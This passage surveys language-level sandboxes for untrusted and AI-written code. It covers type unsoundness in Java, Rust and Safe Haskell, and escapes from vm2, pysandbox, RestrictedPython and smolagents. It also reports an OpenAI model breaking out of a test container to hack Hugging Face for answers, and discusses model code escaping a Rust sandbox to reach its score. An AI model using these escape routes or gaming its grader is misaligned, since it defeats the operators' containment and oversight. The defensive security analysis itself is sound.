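Testing a type system by compiling example programs can also give misleading results. No algorithm can always infer the type arguments that a Java program omits, so compilers use different strategies. Some compilers rejected the first example by accident but accepted a variation on it.

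### The second check in the JVM

When one of these programs runs, the JVM stops it with an error. Java's compiler supports generics but the JVM does not, so the JVM treats a list of strings and a list of integers as the same type. The compiler therefore inserts casts where values come out of generic code, and the JVM checks each cast at run time. A cast to string fails if the value is an integer.

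In *Java is Unsound*, Tate attributes this to luck. The casts exist so that new code can work with code written before generics. If Sun had given up that compatibility, or had built generics into the JVM, nothing would have caught the error, and a program could have used it to reach raw memory and run an attacker's code. Java's designers planned run-time checks for the holes they left on purpose, such as the array rule described in the previous section, but they had not planned for this one.

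Java's source language was therefore unsound for twelve years without giving applets any new power. Saraswat's flaw was more serious because it was in how the JVM itself defined a type, and no later check enforced type safety. An unsoundness bug in a compiler breaks a sandbox only if nothing after the compiler enforces the same rule.

The JVM enforces less than the compiler does, though. It distinguishes an integer from a string, but not a list of integers from a list of strings. Some sandboxes, such as Scala's safe mode for agent-written code, depend on finer distinctions in the source types, and the JVM is not guaranteed to catch the compiler's mistakes about them.

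In 2016 the Java team planned to fix the hole, and Amin and Tate expected the fix to break few or no real programs. Scala's developers had found related holes that did not involve null. They saw no principled way to fix them all, deferred the work, and relied on the JVM in the meantime.

### Rust's lifetimes

Rust has no null references in ordinary code, so it avoids this flaw. But it compiles to machine code, and although the program still checks array indexes as it runs, nothing checks its types again after compilation.

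Unlike Java, Rust also relies on its types to keep programs from using freed memory. Java frees an object's memory only when the program can no longer reach it. Rust usually frees a value when the function that owns it returns, at a point the compiler works out in advance. A reference that outlived its value would point to memory that the program may since have reused. The type of every reference therefore includes a lifetime, the stretch of the program during which the reference is valid. The compiler rejects programs that might use a reference after its lifetime ends.

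A long-lived reference can safely stand in for a short-lived one, so lifetimes have subtypes too. But substituting a subtype can be unsafe when the program can change the data. The rules for which substitutions are safe are called variance. Rust's *Subtyping and Variance*, part of a guide to unsafe Rust, gives an example with pets. A function that can replace any animal with another receives somebody's cat and replaces it with a dog, and the owner's code then calls the meow method on the dog. Rust prevents this by not allowing a mutable reference to a cat to be used as a mutable reference to an animal. *Nested borrows and invariance* gives a similar example with lifetimes. A function receives a list that may hold only strings that last for the whole program. If the function could treat it as a list of shorter-lived strings, it could add a reference to a local string, and that reference would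 dangle once the function returned.

On 28 May 2015, less than two weeks after the release of Rust 1.0, a programmer reported a hole in these rules, now issue 25860. The hole comes from combining variance with implied bounds. Implied bounds let a function that takes a reference to another reference assume that the inner one lives at least as long as the outer one, without the programmer saying so. Without using the "unsafe" keyword, a program can combine the two features to treat a short-lived reference as one that lasts forever, and then read freed memory. As in Java, the compiler relied on a constraint that it had inferred but that nothing in the program guaranteed.

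Rust's developers labelled the issue unsound and gave it medium priority. Almost nine years later, other programmers used it in a public joke project that corrupts memory with only "safe" code. By September 2025, a test in Rust's own source code required the compiler to reject a program of this kind, but the fix does not cover every kind of function pointer, so part of the issue remains.

In June 2023, the GitHub user danielhenrymantilla (2023) reported another lifetime flaw, which was still open in May 2025. Its label describes a soundness hole as the "worst kind of bug", yet issue 25860 has only medium priority. Part of the reason for that priority is probably that any repair to a type checker makes it reject programs it used to accept, some of which may be harmless and in use.

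If a host banned the unsafe keyword and then compiled and ran strangers' Rust code, only the type checker would protect it when the code ran. If it accepted whole packages, it would also be exposed during compilation, because a Rust package can include build scripts and macros that run on the compiling machine with the user's permissions. Systems that use Rust to run untrusted code generally don't rely on Rust's type checker to contain it. Wasmtime, for example, is written in Rust but confines its guests by the rules of WebAssembly.

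### Unsafe code in Rust libraries

Even a perfect type checker would not guarantee the safety of code inside Rust's unsafe blocks. Rust's standard library needs such code, for example, to implement a pointer that several parts of a program can own together. The library counts the owners and frees the memory when the last one has finished, but the type checker cannot verify that the counting is correct. Ordinary programs can use the pointer without writing unsafe code themselves, but their safety still depends on the library being correct.

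*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan, Krebbers and colleagues, 2018) gives a machine-checked soundness proof for a small language modelled on Rust. It proves that every typing rule is sound and that the unsafe code in several libraries behaves as its types require. A program made only of type-checked code and verified libraries therefore has no memory errors and no data races (clashes between threads that use the same memory without coordination).

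The verified libraries included models of Rust's shared pointers and locks. The work also exposed a mistake in the standard library, which had let threads share access to a lock's contents in a case where this was unsafe. But the small language left out much of Rust, including traits, its system of shared interfaces. Because the proof covers only a model, it cannot rule out a hole in the actual compiler like the one reported in 2015.

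Most Rust libraries have no safety proof, so Bae, Kim and colleagues wrote *Rudra* (2021), a program that scans unsafe code for three common kinds of mistake. It scanned Rust's whole public registry, about 43,000 packages, in 6.5 hours and found 264 previously unreported memory-safety bugs. These led to 112 security advisories, which accounted for about half of the memory-safety bugs that had been recorded in Rust's advisory database since 2016.

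One of Rudra's three patterns, unsafe code that relies on a caller-supplied function to behave correctly, matters especially for sandboxes. For instance, a library might call such a function to find out how much data to expect, then use the result without checking it. Honest callers supply functions that return the correct size, so the bug can stay hidden for years. A hostile guest can supply one that returns a false size, and the type checker will accept the guest's program because every value in it has the right type.

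Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. Most of the published entries are memory errors in C and C++ programs. One entry is a use of freed memory in a Rust source file of Suricata, a network monitor written in C and Rust. Another is a flaw in gitoxide, a Rust implementation of the version-control tool Git, through which a malicious repository could run commands on the user's machine. Memory safety does not protect against the second flaw. The list is a poor guide to how Rust compares with C, since Anthropic chose which projects to examine and has not yet published the details of most findings.

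### A flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor

A virtual machine monitor runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, so cloud companies can put different customers' work on the same hardware. Writing the monitor in a memory-safe language helps protect the host. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a memory error in a production monitor written in a memory-safe language.

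The researchers used the same simple procedure for all the bugs they described. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability. Claude rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and separate copies of Mythos Preview then worked on different files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to test its guesses. A final copy judged whether the reported bugs were real and worth attention.

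The monitor's error was in an unsafe operation, and it let a malicious guest write outside its permitted memory into that of the host process. A guest could easily crash the host this way, but Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, although it had done so with many other bugs. Carlini and colleagues note that a monitor cannot avoid unsafe operations altogether, because code that controls hardware has to work with raw memory addresses.

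They did not name the monitor, which was still unpatched when they wrote. It was probably Firecracker, an open-source monitor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote in Rust. On the day their report came out, AWS announced an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. This identification is based only on the matching date, type of flaw and finder.

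According to AWS, an attacker needed administrator rights inside the virtual machine to exploit the flaw. It was in an optional component that is off by default, and running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The flaw affected no AWS service, and new versions of Firecracker fixed it. If this was the same flaw, those conditions may explain why the model only caused a crash. AWS still treated code execution as possible, and one model's failure is weak evidence that a more capable model or a patient human would also fail.

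Rust helps a defender because, apart from compiler bugs, memory errors have to originate in unsafe code, which makes up a small part of most programs. But a model trying to escape a Rust host can also search for the keyword "unsafe" and start reading there.

### Safe Haskell

GHC, the main Haskell compiler, has included Safe Haskell since version 7.2. This feature is meant to make the type checker strong enough to confine hostile code. David Terei and colleagues published its design in 2012.

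Haskell suits sandboxing because types normally show whether code has side effects. A function from numbers to numbers can only compute, while anything that reads a file or sends mail has a type marked IO. But GHC also provides ways around this. The most obvious is unsafePerformIO, which runs an IO action and returns the result as if it were pure. If guest code can call it, the types no longer show whether that code has side effects.

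The *Safe Haskell* chapter of the GHC compiler's manual describes a host that runs plugins from untrusted authors. The host defines a restricted kind of action, RIO, by wrapping IO. It exports one operation to read files and one to write them, and both first check the file's name against a policy. Every plugin must be an RIO action, and the host keeps the wrapping function private so that plugins cannot wrap IO actions themselves. Safe Haskell makes types and module boundaries reliable enough to build this sandbox, but it does not supply the sandbox itself.

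To do so, it bans unsafePerformIO and bans or limits a number of other features:

| Feature | Rule for safe code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Template Haskell, which generates code during compilation | Forbidden | It can reach another module's private constructors |
| Calls to functions in other languages | Only with an IO type | A foreign function could have side effects despite a pure type |
| Rewrite rules for the optimizer | Ignored | They could change what other code means |
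| Overlapping instances, which compete to supply an operation | Restricted at each use | An imported module could change how existing code behaves |
| Generalized newtype deriving, which reuses another type's code | Forbidden | It can cross module boundaries |
| Hand-written descriptions of a type's structure | Forbidden | They may not match the type |

Safe code can import only trusted modules. A module is trusted if it is safe code whose imports are all trusted, or if its author marks it "Trustworthy", promising that other code cannot misuse the unsafe code inside it. GHC cannot check this promise, and anyone can make it, including the guest's author. An optional setting makes GHC accept a Trustworthy module only if it comes from a package the user has chosen to trust. The setting is off by default because it made ordinary packages compile on some machines and fail on others, depending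 on which packages each user trusted. A host that needs a sandbox has to turn it on.

The manual also warns that Safe Haskell does not cover compilation. Source code can make GHC start other programs during compilation, so the host needs some other barrier at that stage.

The best-known soundness bug in this area involved generalized newtype deriving. A newtype has the same representation in memory as an existing type, but the type checker treats it as a separate type. The deriving feature lets the new type reuse functions written for the old one. The Stack Overflow user Philip JF explained that in older versions of GHC, combining this feature with certain newer type features could amount to an unchecked cast. GHC 7.8 fixed the bug with "roles", annotations that control when the compiler may swap one type for another inside a larger type.

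Safe Haskell still excluded the feature. According to the GHC issue *GeneralizedNewtypeDeriving is still not Safe*, a module's author now has to hide a type's constructors and also give its parameters the strictest role to make the type fully private. An author who forgets the second step lets outsiders convert values in ways that break the module's assumptions. For example, a sorted collection could be converted to a type with a different sorting order, and searches in it would then fail. The mailing-list thread *Generalized Newtype Deriving not allowed in Safe Haskell* (2015) describes the feature as now sound at the level of types but still able to break abstractions. Timany and colleagues give an invented example of the same problem, a "gremlin" instruction that respects every type but corrupts a private counter.

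Safe Haskell has taken a lot of work to maintain. Richard Eisenberg, a GHC developer, asked on a mailing list who would suffer if it disappeared. He estimated that it required hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate logic that people with limited time had to understand and maintain. In a later discussion, *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, one participant called it confusing and a net loss for Haskell's users. Others pointed out that testing services already run strangers' code safely by isolating it in other ways, though a few online Haskell tools used some form of restriction within the language. The complaints resemble Oracle's about the Security Manager, since in both cases the maintainers had to keep supporting a feature with few users.

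Unlike the Security Manager, Safe Haskell has survived, and GHC's manual still described it in September 2026. By May 2026, according to a notice from Marge Bot (2026), the account that merges changes to GHC, Wolfgang Jeltsch had replaced the label "Trustworthy" with "Safe" in the compiler's base library wherever possible. With each replacement, the compiler checks a module's safety instead of relying on its author's promise, which slightly reduces the trusted computing base.

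### Whether an unsoundness bug is a security flaw

Honest programmers rarely run into holes like these, so language developers have often given them low priority. This is reasonable, because most people who compile a program either wrote it or already trust its author. A Rust programmer who wants to corrupt memory can use the unsafe keyword, and a stranger who persuades someone to build a malicious Rust package can attack through its build script. For these users, an unsoundness bug gives an attacker nothing new, and treating each one as an emergency would take time away from bugs that do harm.

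When readers objected that nobody would ever write his example, Tate replied, "Soundness is a security guarantee, not a usability concern." What matters, he argued, is whether somebody can write the program. A malicious programmer who can write it can get around protections that other people rely on.

Tate is right wherever the type checker is supposed to protect something valuable from an untrusted author's code. Elsewhere, a medium priority can be reasonable. But a compiler's developers do not decide how people use it. If a company trains a model to write Rust, forbids unsafe code and runs each answer in the same process as the program that scores it, the company is using the Rust compiler as a sandbox. Every open soundness issue is then a possible way for the model's code to reach the score, and many of the issue reports include a working example that may have been in the model's training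 data.

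## JavaScript and Python interpreters for untrusted code

JavaScript and Python do not type-check a guest program before it runs. Their interpreters check each operation as it happens, so a guest still cannot turn a number into a reference. The weakness of both languages is that a guest can follow the references it already has to objects it should not reach. Developers have tried for decades to confine guest code from within each language, and the problem has become more pressing because many AI agents now act by writing short programs that the host runs immediately.

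### Why a list of forbidden names is never complete

A guest program may still be able to open files after its host removes the name of the file-opening function from the guest's scope, because the function still exists elsewhere in the process. In both JavaScript and Python, nearly every value, even a string, links to the class or constructor that made it, which in turn links to other classes and functions. A Python function also links to the global variables of the module that defined it, and JavaScript's constructor for functions can turn text into running code that can access the interpreter's global variables. A chain of such lookups often leads from a harmless value to everything the host can do, without breaking any type rules.

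The objects in the process can be drawn as dots, with an arrow for each lookup the language permits from one object to another. The guest is confined only if no path of arrows leads from the objects it starts with to a dangerous one. A filter deletes arrows, but an attacker can escape if the filter's author missed even one path. Rees's environment had few arrows to begin with, so Lisa could just ask what objects a program held. Java's reflection adds arrows too, but the Security Manager could check their use.

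New releases of a language add ways to get from one object to another, so a filter that was once complete may no longer be. The built-in types also depend on a large amount of C or C++ code, and a memory error there can defeat any filter written in the language itself. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes the Python developer Victor Stinner, who warned that untrusted code with access only to Python's text type already uses about 20,000 lines of C.

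### vm2 and its escapes

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, includes a module called vm that gives code its own set of global variables. This keeps names from clashing, but it does not stop the code from following references back to the host. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and tells developers not to run untrusted code with it.

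The vm2 library tries to build a sandbox on top of this module. It places proxies between the guest and the host's objects. A proxy stands in for another object and intercepts every operation on it. When the guest reads a host object's constructor, for example, vm2 can return a harmless substitute. vm2 also replaces the function that loads modules, so the host can choose which libraries the guest can use. Host and guest can call each other directly without copying data between processes. Snyk, a security company that tracks packages, put vm2's downloads at about 1.48 million a week in June 2026, though many downloads of any such package come from automated builds.

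Patrik Simek started vm2 about nine years before he discontinued it in 2023. According to its old README, vm2 was immune to all known methods of attack, which could mean at most that the maintainers had patched every escape they knew of. In 2021 a GitHub user who signed as Cris asked them to publish security advisories and listed eight earlier escapes that had none. Any count of escapes based on advisories is therefore too low for the early years.

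In April 2023 researchers disclosed three escapes from vm2 in less than two weeks. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library* (2023) covered one on 10 April, and its *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023) covered two more on 20 April. All three scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and let a guest run code on the host machine. At least two exploited the way vm2 handled errors. Errors are hard to filter because they can cross the boundary between host and guest without being passed deliberately. If host code fails while working for the guest, the guest may receive an error object that belongs to the host and still has its links to the host.

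SeungHyun Lee of KAIST in South Korea then found escapes that a maintainer could not fix, according to the GitHub thread *Discontinued*. Simek announced the end of the project. He blamed Node's growing complexity and wrote that recent reports had shown the project was not viable in the long term. He recommended that users move to another library, isolated-vm.

The vm2 project resumed releases with version 3.10.0 on 24 October 2025, more than two years after the previous release, according to Snyk's *vm2*. In January 2026, heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported a critical escape in which a guest evaded the filtering of callbacks, the functions that a program registers to run later. By 8 May, CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) had described advisories for thirteen critical flaws. The maintainers released six versions that month,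 and Snyk then listed no known flaws in the last of these, 3.11.5.

That clean record did not last, and GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists at least 45 advisories for 2026, compared with four for 2023. Many of them concern version 3.11.5 or later. Another database page, *VM2*, counts 41 numbered vulnerabilities up to 12 June 2026, and Kodem's *vm2 vulnerabilities* lists 25 with later numbers. In late September, OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass* (2026) rated one of these later flaws critical.

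Some of the 45 advisories describe information leaks, ways to crash the host or ways around a time limit rather than complete escapes, and many apply only if the host has chosen a risky configuration. Going by GitLab's summaries, 24 of the 45 concern the modules that a guest can load, as opposed to the objects of the language itself. One list of dangerous modules left out a module that starts other programs. In another case, banning the file module did not ban a newer version of it. Several advisories describe modules that vm2 had wrapped as read-only. The guest could not alter these modules but could call their functions, which acted with the host's authority. One such function could change which certificates the whole process trusted. These functions are confused deputies, and perfect proxies would not help, because the guest uses the functions as their authors intended.

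At least eight of the advisories describe a way around an earlier fix. For example, one option lets guests create their own sandboxes, and Sinha (2026) reported in *vm2* that a guest could use it to escape the outer sandbox's limits on modules and run commands on the host. The maintainers had a check against one dangerous combination of settings, but two other advisories describe equivalent settings that it missed. Another author complains that four previous reports had relied on the same basic step, which nobody had ever blocked.

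Updating Node without changing vm2 could also weaken a host's sandbox. At least five of the 45 advisories apply to specific recent Node versions, as does an escape described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), which works only on Node 25.

vm2's developers also publish a document of known attacks, together with rules that the code must follow to stop them. One advisory points out that the code did not enforce a rule that the document claimed it did. Another reports that a pattern the developers had removed from one file on 1 May was still present in a second file. Amin and Tate found the hole in Java by a similar comparison, and a model could check every place in the repository where one of these rules should apply.

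GitLab's summaries generally do not describe how the finders worked, so they don't show how much AI contributed to the jump in 2026. The revival of vm2 may account for much of the increase, because researchers once again had a maintainer to report to. The database page counts no vm2 flaw among those that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had marked as actively exploited. This is somewhat reassuring, but CISA would not necessarily hear of attacks on small private services.

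vm2's maintainers now write in the README that new bypasses will probably appear, and they strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. They still consider vm2 useful for code from known authors, such as plugins from vetted developers, when other barriers are in place. Code from a capable model fits this use poorly, even when the model works for the host's owner, because a hostile web page or document might influence what it writes.

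The isolated-vm library gives each guest a separate heap, the memory in which the JavaScript engine stores objects. Host and guest share a process, but ordinary references do not cross between their heaps. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Isolated-Vm package* lists one advisory for 2021 and one for 2022. Both concern the interface between host and guest, where a host could hand over a reference that exposed too much or accept prepared code that an attacker had tampered with. According to vm2's README, isolated-vm is in maintenance mode and its users have to update the engine themselves.

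### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript, which the Endo project maintains, keeps most of the language but changes what a program can reach at the start. Its three main parts are called Lockdown, Harden and Compartment. Lockdown freezes the built-in objects that all programs share, such as the one from which every array inherits its methods. Two of vm2's 2026 advisories describe guests that changed these shared objects in the host, which let the attacker control how the host's own arrays and functions behaved. After Lockdown runs, neither guests nor the host can change these objects.

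A compartment has its own global object and modules, and the host decides what to put there. A new compartment's global object has no function for opening files unless the host adds one. According to the project's website, HardenedJS, a program in a compartment "can execute but not escape". Compartments take the same capability approach that Rees used, but in a language that was not designed for it.

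Harden freezes an object that the host wants to share, along with everything the guest can reach from it by looking up properties. It does not freeze private state that the object's functions can change. In an example in the documentation of SES, the package that implements Hardened JavaScript, the host shares a frozen object whose only function adds one to a private counter. The guest cannot replace the function or set the counter to a number of its choice, but it can increase the counter by calling the function. The host's programmer therefore still has to decide whether an object's functions are safe to share.

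GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* lists two flaws in ses as of July 2026. The serious one dates from August 2023, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023). The maintainers explain in Endo's *Disclosure of Hardened JavaScript shim (ses) vulnerability CVE-2023-39532* that a guest could use the host's dynamic import, a feature that loads a module while a program runs. On Node, this could let the guest run any code with the user's authority. The maintainers patched every affected series of versions. The other flaw, from 2025, let guests see some variables that a web page had declared at the top level of a script.

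Both flaws involved syntax or variable scope, which freezing objects does not control. Dynamic import is part of the language's grammar, so the host cannot withhold it by leaving a name out of the compartment. Still, two advisories is a far better record than vm2's. The design probably explains part of the difference, since Hardened JavaScript does not need to disguise the host's objects, and a lack of attention from attackers may explain another part. However, compartments share the host's thread, so a guest can block the host by running an endless loop.

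*secure-eval-worker* (Collina, 2026) combines capabilities with a stronger barrier. It runs guest code in a separate worker with few permissions, and the guest gets further authority only through functions the host supplies. The tool also limits the resources a guest can use.

### How pysandbox failed

Python once shipped two modules for restricted execution, rexec and Bastion, but its developers disabled them in 2003 because of security holes. In 2010 the developer Tav wrote a small sandbox that hid sensitive attributes and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) recalls that he still saw promise in the idea, added more protections, and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010.

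A bot on a French chat channel let users run Python in the sandbox, and most who used it were trying to break out. The first hole, which appeared after three months, let guest code change the table of built-in functions, including those the sandbox relied on. Stinner would have preferred a special read-only table, but the standard interpreter, CPython, required an ordinary dictionary. He had to block common ways of editing any dictionary, and someone soon found another way. Seven months later he removed the time limit because it had no effect on long computations inside C code.

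In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two more holes in less than a day. The first exploited the way Python reports a syntax error. The interpreter quotes the faulty line, and a guest could make it quote lines from any file on the disk. The second exploited error reports, which link to the function calls in progress when the error occurred. A guest could follow those calls back to the host's variables.

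Stinner took the syntax error hole as proof that a sandbox inside CPython could not work. Blocking every function meant for opening files was not enough if an unrelated function could read a file while doing something else. He also noted that someone would have to audit over 126,000 lines of C in just two of the main directories of Python 3.4, and that one bug anywhere could be enough to break the sandbox. In *Add a frozendict builtin type*, Stinner (2012) had already admitted that his design was mostly a blacklist, so any omission would be a vulnerability.

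The sandbox had also become nearly useless. A guest could not delete an entry from a dictionary, and a host could not pass arbitrary objects to a guest. Stinner thought it impractical for anything much more complex than arithmetic, although several companies had asked about using it in production. These restrictions matter as much as the security holes, because developers will switch off a sandbox that breaks ordinary programs. Stinner advised putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox.

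PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, already had a similar sandbox. It runs any Python code in a separate process and turns every attempt at input or output into a message to a trusted program, which decides what to do. PyPy's documentation contrasts this approach with restricting the language, and points to pysandbox to explain the choice.

In the thread *The pysandbox project is broken*, Coghlan (2013) quoted Glenn Linderman's argument that if the problem lay in Python's design, a new implementation would not help, but a restricted subset enforced by a compiler might still be a useful language. D'Aprano (2013) asked in the same thread whether somebody should write an independent implementation of Python designed for sandboxing from the start. Developers have since tried both approaches.

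### Rewriting Python into a safer subset

RestrictedPython, which is older than pysandbox, comes from Zope, a web server that lets people write small scripts through their browsers. It parses a script into a syntax tree, a structured form of the program, and rejects some constructs, including names that begin with an underscore, which Python uses for many of its internal links. It rewrites others, for instance by turning each attribute lookup into a call to a guard function. The host supplies the guards and decides what they allow. Python then compiles and runs the rewritten program at close to normal speed.

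The Zope developers' documentation describes RestrictedPython as a help in building a sandbox, not as a sandbox or a secured environment. The developers published at least four advisories between July 2023 and January 2025. One involved a path through the interpreter's record of running functions, the same kind of path that a challenger had used against pysandbox ten years earlier. Two more involved information that guest code could read through text formatting or error objects without passing the guards. The fourth came from a type confusion bug in CPython, in a form of error handling added in Python 3.11. RestrictedPython's rules could have prevented that bug only by forbidding the new feature, which the developers then did.

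*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Capital One that applies a related idea to code from language models. The system parses a program and compares the syntax tree with a list of permitted grammar, functions and packages. If the program passes, the system walks through the tree and executes the program one statement at a time. For the assignment x = 1 + 3, it handles the two numbers, then the addition, then the variable, and it can apply a rule at each step. It can also limit how deeply loops are nested, set a time limit on each external tool, and send tool calls through a separate service. If it blocks a program, another model generates an explanation so that the model that wrote the code can try again.

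To test STELP, Shinde and colleagues took 164 short programming problems with safe solutions and used Llama 3.3 70B to insert twelve kinds of fault. Human reviewers removed the bad examples, which left 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all of them and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a tool from Meta that looks for suspicious patterns, blocked 68% and allowed 93%. STELP's median delay was 0.19 milliseconds, although the slowest program took 520 milliseconds longer than in ordinary Python.

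These results show that STELP stops common mistakes, but they give little evidence about escapes. The inserted faults include endless loops, attempts to open a password file, and writes past the end of a list, which Python already stops. The type confusion example is a function call with an unsuitable argument, and the interpreter itself does not confuse any types. Shinde and colleagues limited the test configuration to the smallest set of permissions that let the safe programs run. A permission list fitted to 164 simple programs can be much stricter than one for a working agent, which needs more functions and packages.

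Sample size is another limitation. Even if the 470 programs were a random sample of attacks, blocking all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, and a model that searches deliberately could find a much rarer hole. In a test of STELP's explanations, Llama 3.3 turned 90.2% of the blocked programs into acceptable ones in fewer than two retries. Like a compiler's diagnostics, these explanations could also help an attacker.

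### Interpreters for code that models write

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, publishes smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python. Its local executor walks the syntax tree of the model's program and carries out each operation itself, instead of handing the whole program to CPython. By default, a program can import only a short list of modules, such as those for math and dates, and the executor stops it after a set number of operations. But the program's values are still ordinary Python objects with their usual links to other objects, so security also depends partly on filtering out dangerous attributes and functions.

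Hugging Face warns in its documentation that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and that a determined attacker or a model fine-tuned to be malicious might escape. It recommends remote sandboxes or containers for stronger protection. At least two published escapes from 2025 support this warning, and neither required a flaw in CPython. In one, a program could use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. The other exploited the executor's incomplete checks on some of Python's special attributes.

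Monty, which the software company Pydantic released in early 2026, is much closer to what D'Aprano had asked about. It is a new interpreter, written in Rust, for a small part of Python. Monty does not use CPython's objects, so the many links among those objects are absent unless someone rebuilds them. A program has no direct access to files, the network or the host's settings. It can call only the functions that the host provides, which are its capabilities. Pydantic promises that Monty blocks all other access to the host and starts a program within microseconds, whereas a container may need a large fraction of a second.

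The tradeoff is that Monty leaves out large parts of Python. At its release it had no classes and only fragments of the standard library, and it could not run third-party packages. Most human programmers could not work within these limits, but an agent that only needs to call three tools and combine the results often can. Pydantic called the project experimental, and it has been in use for less than a year, which is too short for its record of flaws to be much evidence either way.

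A new interpreter can still give guest code a path to the host if its values are host objects. In *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, Borkent describes this problem in SCI, his interpreter for Clojure. SCI limits guests to chosen functions and by default does not let them read or write files. On a JavaScript host, however, its values are ordinary JavaScript values, and a few of its default functions can read any of their properties. A guest can follow those properties to the host's function constructor and from there to the rest of the process. Borkent learned of this from a report about a diagram tool that a public web service was running.

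Monty appears to avoid this mistake because its values are Rust data that don't depend on a JavaScript or Python runtime. Its remaining risks are possible memory errors in any unsafe code in the interpreter or its libraries, interpreter mistakes that could let a guest exhaust the host's memory, and host functions that could act as confused deputies. Pydantic can reduce the first two risks by testing a fairly small program, but the third depends on the host functions that each Monty user provides.

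### Comparing the designs

The table covers flaws that a guest could use against the sandbox, including some that only leaked information.

| System | How it confines the guest | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| vm2 | Filters the full language with proxies | At least 45 advisories in 2026 alone |
| isolated-vm | Separate heap in the same process | One advisory in 2021 and one in 2022 |
| Hardened JavaScript | Frozen shared objects and capabilities | One advisory in 2023 and one in 2025 |
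| pysandbox | Filters the full language | At least four holes, 2010 to 2013 |
| RestrictedPython | Rewrites code to call guards | At least four advisories, 2023 to early 2025 |
| STELP | Checks a subset, then executes each statement | No tests against an adapting attacker |
| smolagents' executor | Own interpreter with Python's objects | At least two escapes in 2025 |
| Monty | Own interpreter with its own objects | Too new for a useful count |

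Vulnerability counts are a weak basis for ranking, because they depend on how many people looked and how carefully the developers recorded what they found. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) declined to rank one engine on its vulnerability history in *AI Code Sandboxes*, a study of sandboxes that use virtual machines and containers. The engine had no published vulnerabilities, but they found no public automated testing or academic study of it, so they treated the zero as missing evidence. The same caution applies to Monty and, to a lesser degree, to Hardened JavaScript.

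Filtering a full language has the strongest practical case because existing code and libraries keep working, and vm2 in particular gives fast, direct calls between host and guest. A company that wants its own staff to write plugins may reasonably accept the risk. But filtering is a poor choice for code from a model that might try to escape. vm2's developers have had more than a decade, plenty of outside help and a detailed list of past attacks, and researchers still find new escapes, often very similar to the old ones.

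A safe subset is a better starting point for developers because it lets them reject whatever they have not considered. If Python adds a new kind of statement, a checker that permits only listed statements will refuse it. The subset is also less of a nuisance when a model writes the code than it was for Stinner's users, since a model can usually rewrite a program to fit. But the permitted code still runs on a large interpreter and handles its objects. RestrictedPython's advisories show that even a harmless-looking operation, such as formatting text, can follow links between objects without the guard checks that RestrictedPython inserts into the code it rewrites.

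Writing a small interpreter removes most of those links and much of the trusted code. This approach seems the best of the three for programs that only need to combine a few tools, provided the interpreter's values are not actually host objects. The advantage may shrink as users ask for classes, packages and more of the standard library. A similar problem arose in Java when its library grew beyond what the permission checks could cover. Someone will need to consider what a hostile guest could do with each addition to the interpreter.

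None of these designs removes the need for a barrier around the process if an escape would cause serious harm, and such barriers have their own weaknesses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five AI sandbox products and found that guests could reach between 5 and 12 of 14 operating system features that past attacks had used. One product's default setup still used an engine version chosen 399 days earlier. Willison, in *16 posts tagged “python” and “sandboxing”*, recounts a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a container during a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A guest confined by both an interpreter and a container needs two flaws to escape instead of one, though a single carelessly written host function with access to the outside could still let it past both.

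Some products keep the full Python language and sandbox it with Pyodide, a version of CPython compiled to WebAssembly, which is a compact instruction format that browsers can run. At DEF CON 34 in August, Underhill (2026) reported flaws in Pyodide sandboxes that affected seven products and could expose sensitive host resources.

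## WebAssembly runtimes and their compilers

Engineers at Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Apple designed WebAssembly to run untrusted code in a browser. The main browsers began supporting it in 2017. Programmers usually write in C, Rust or another language, and a compiler turns the program into a WebAssembly module, which the browser translates into machine code.

Other programs can run modules too, by embedding a runtime such as Wasmtime, which is maintained by an industry group called the Bytecode Alliance. Fastly, a company that runs web services close to their users, executes its customers' code this way (The Hacker News, *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes*, 2026). A WebAssembly module starts with no references to the host's objects, whereas vm2 and pysandbox had to hide those objects from the guest code.

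### How WebAssembly confines a module

The runtime first validates the module by type-checking every function. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. Unlike Java bytecode, WebAssembly code consists of nested blocks that declare their types, and a jump can only go to the start or end of a surrounding block. A validator can therefore check a function in a single pass and is much simpler than Java's verifier.

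The guest keeps its data in a linear memory, an array of m bytes numbered from 0. An instruction that reads k bytes takes an index i from the guest and adds a fixed offset o. The read goes ahead only if i + o + k ≤ m. Otherwise the program stops with an error called a trap. The guest can therefore choose any index and still reach only its own bytes.

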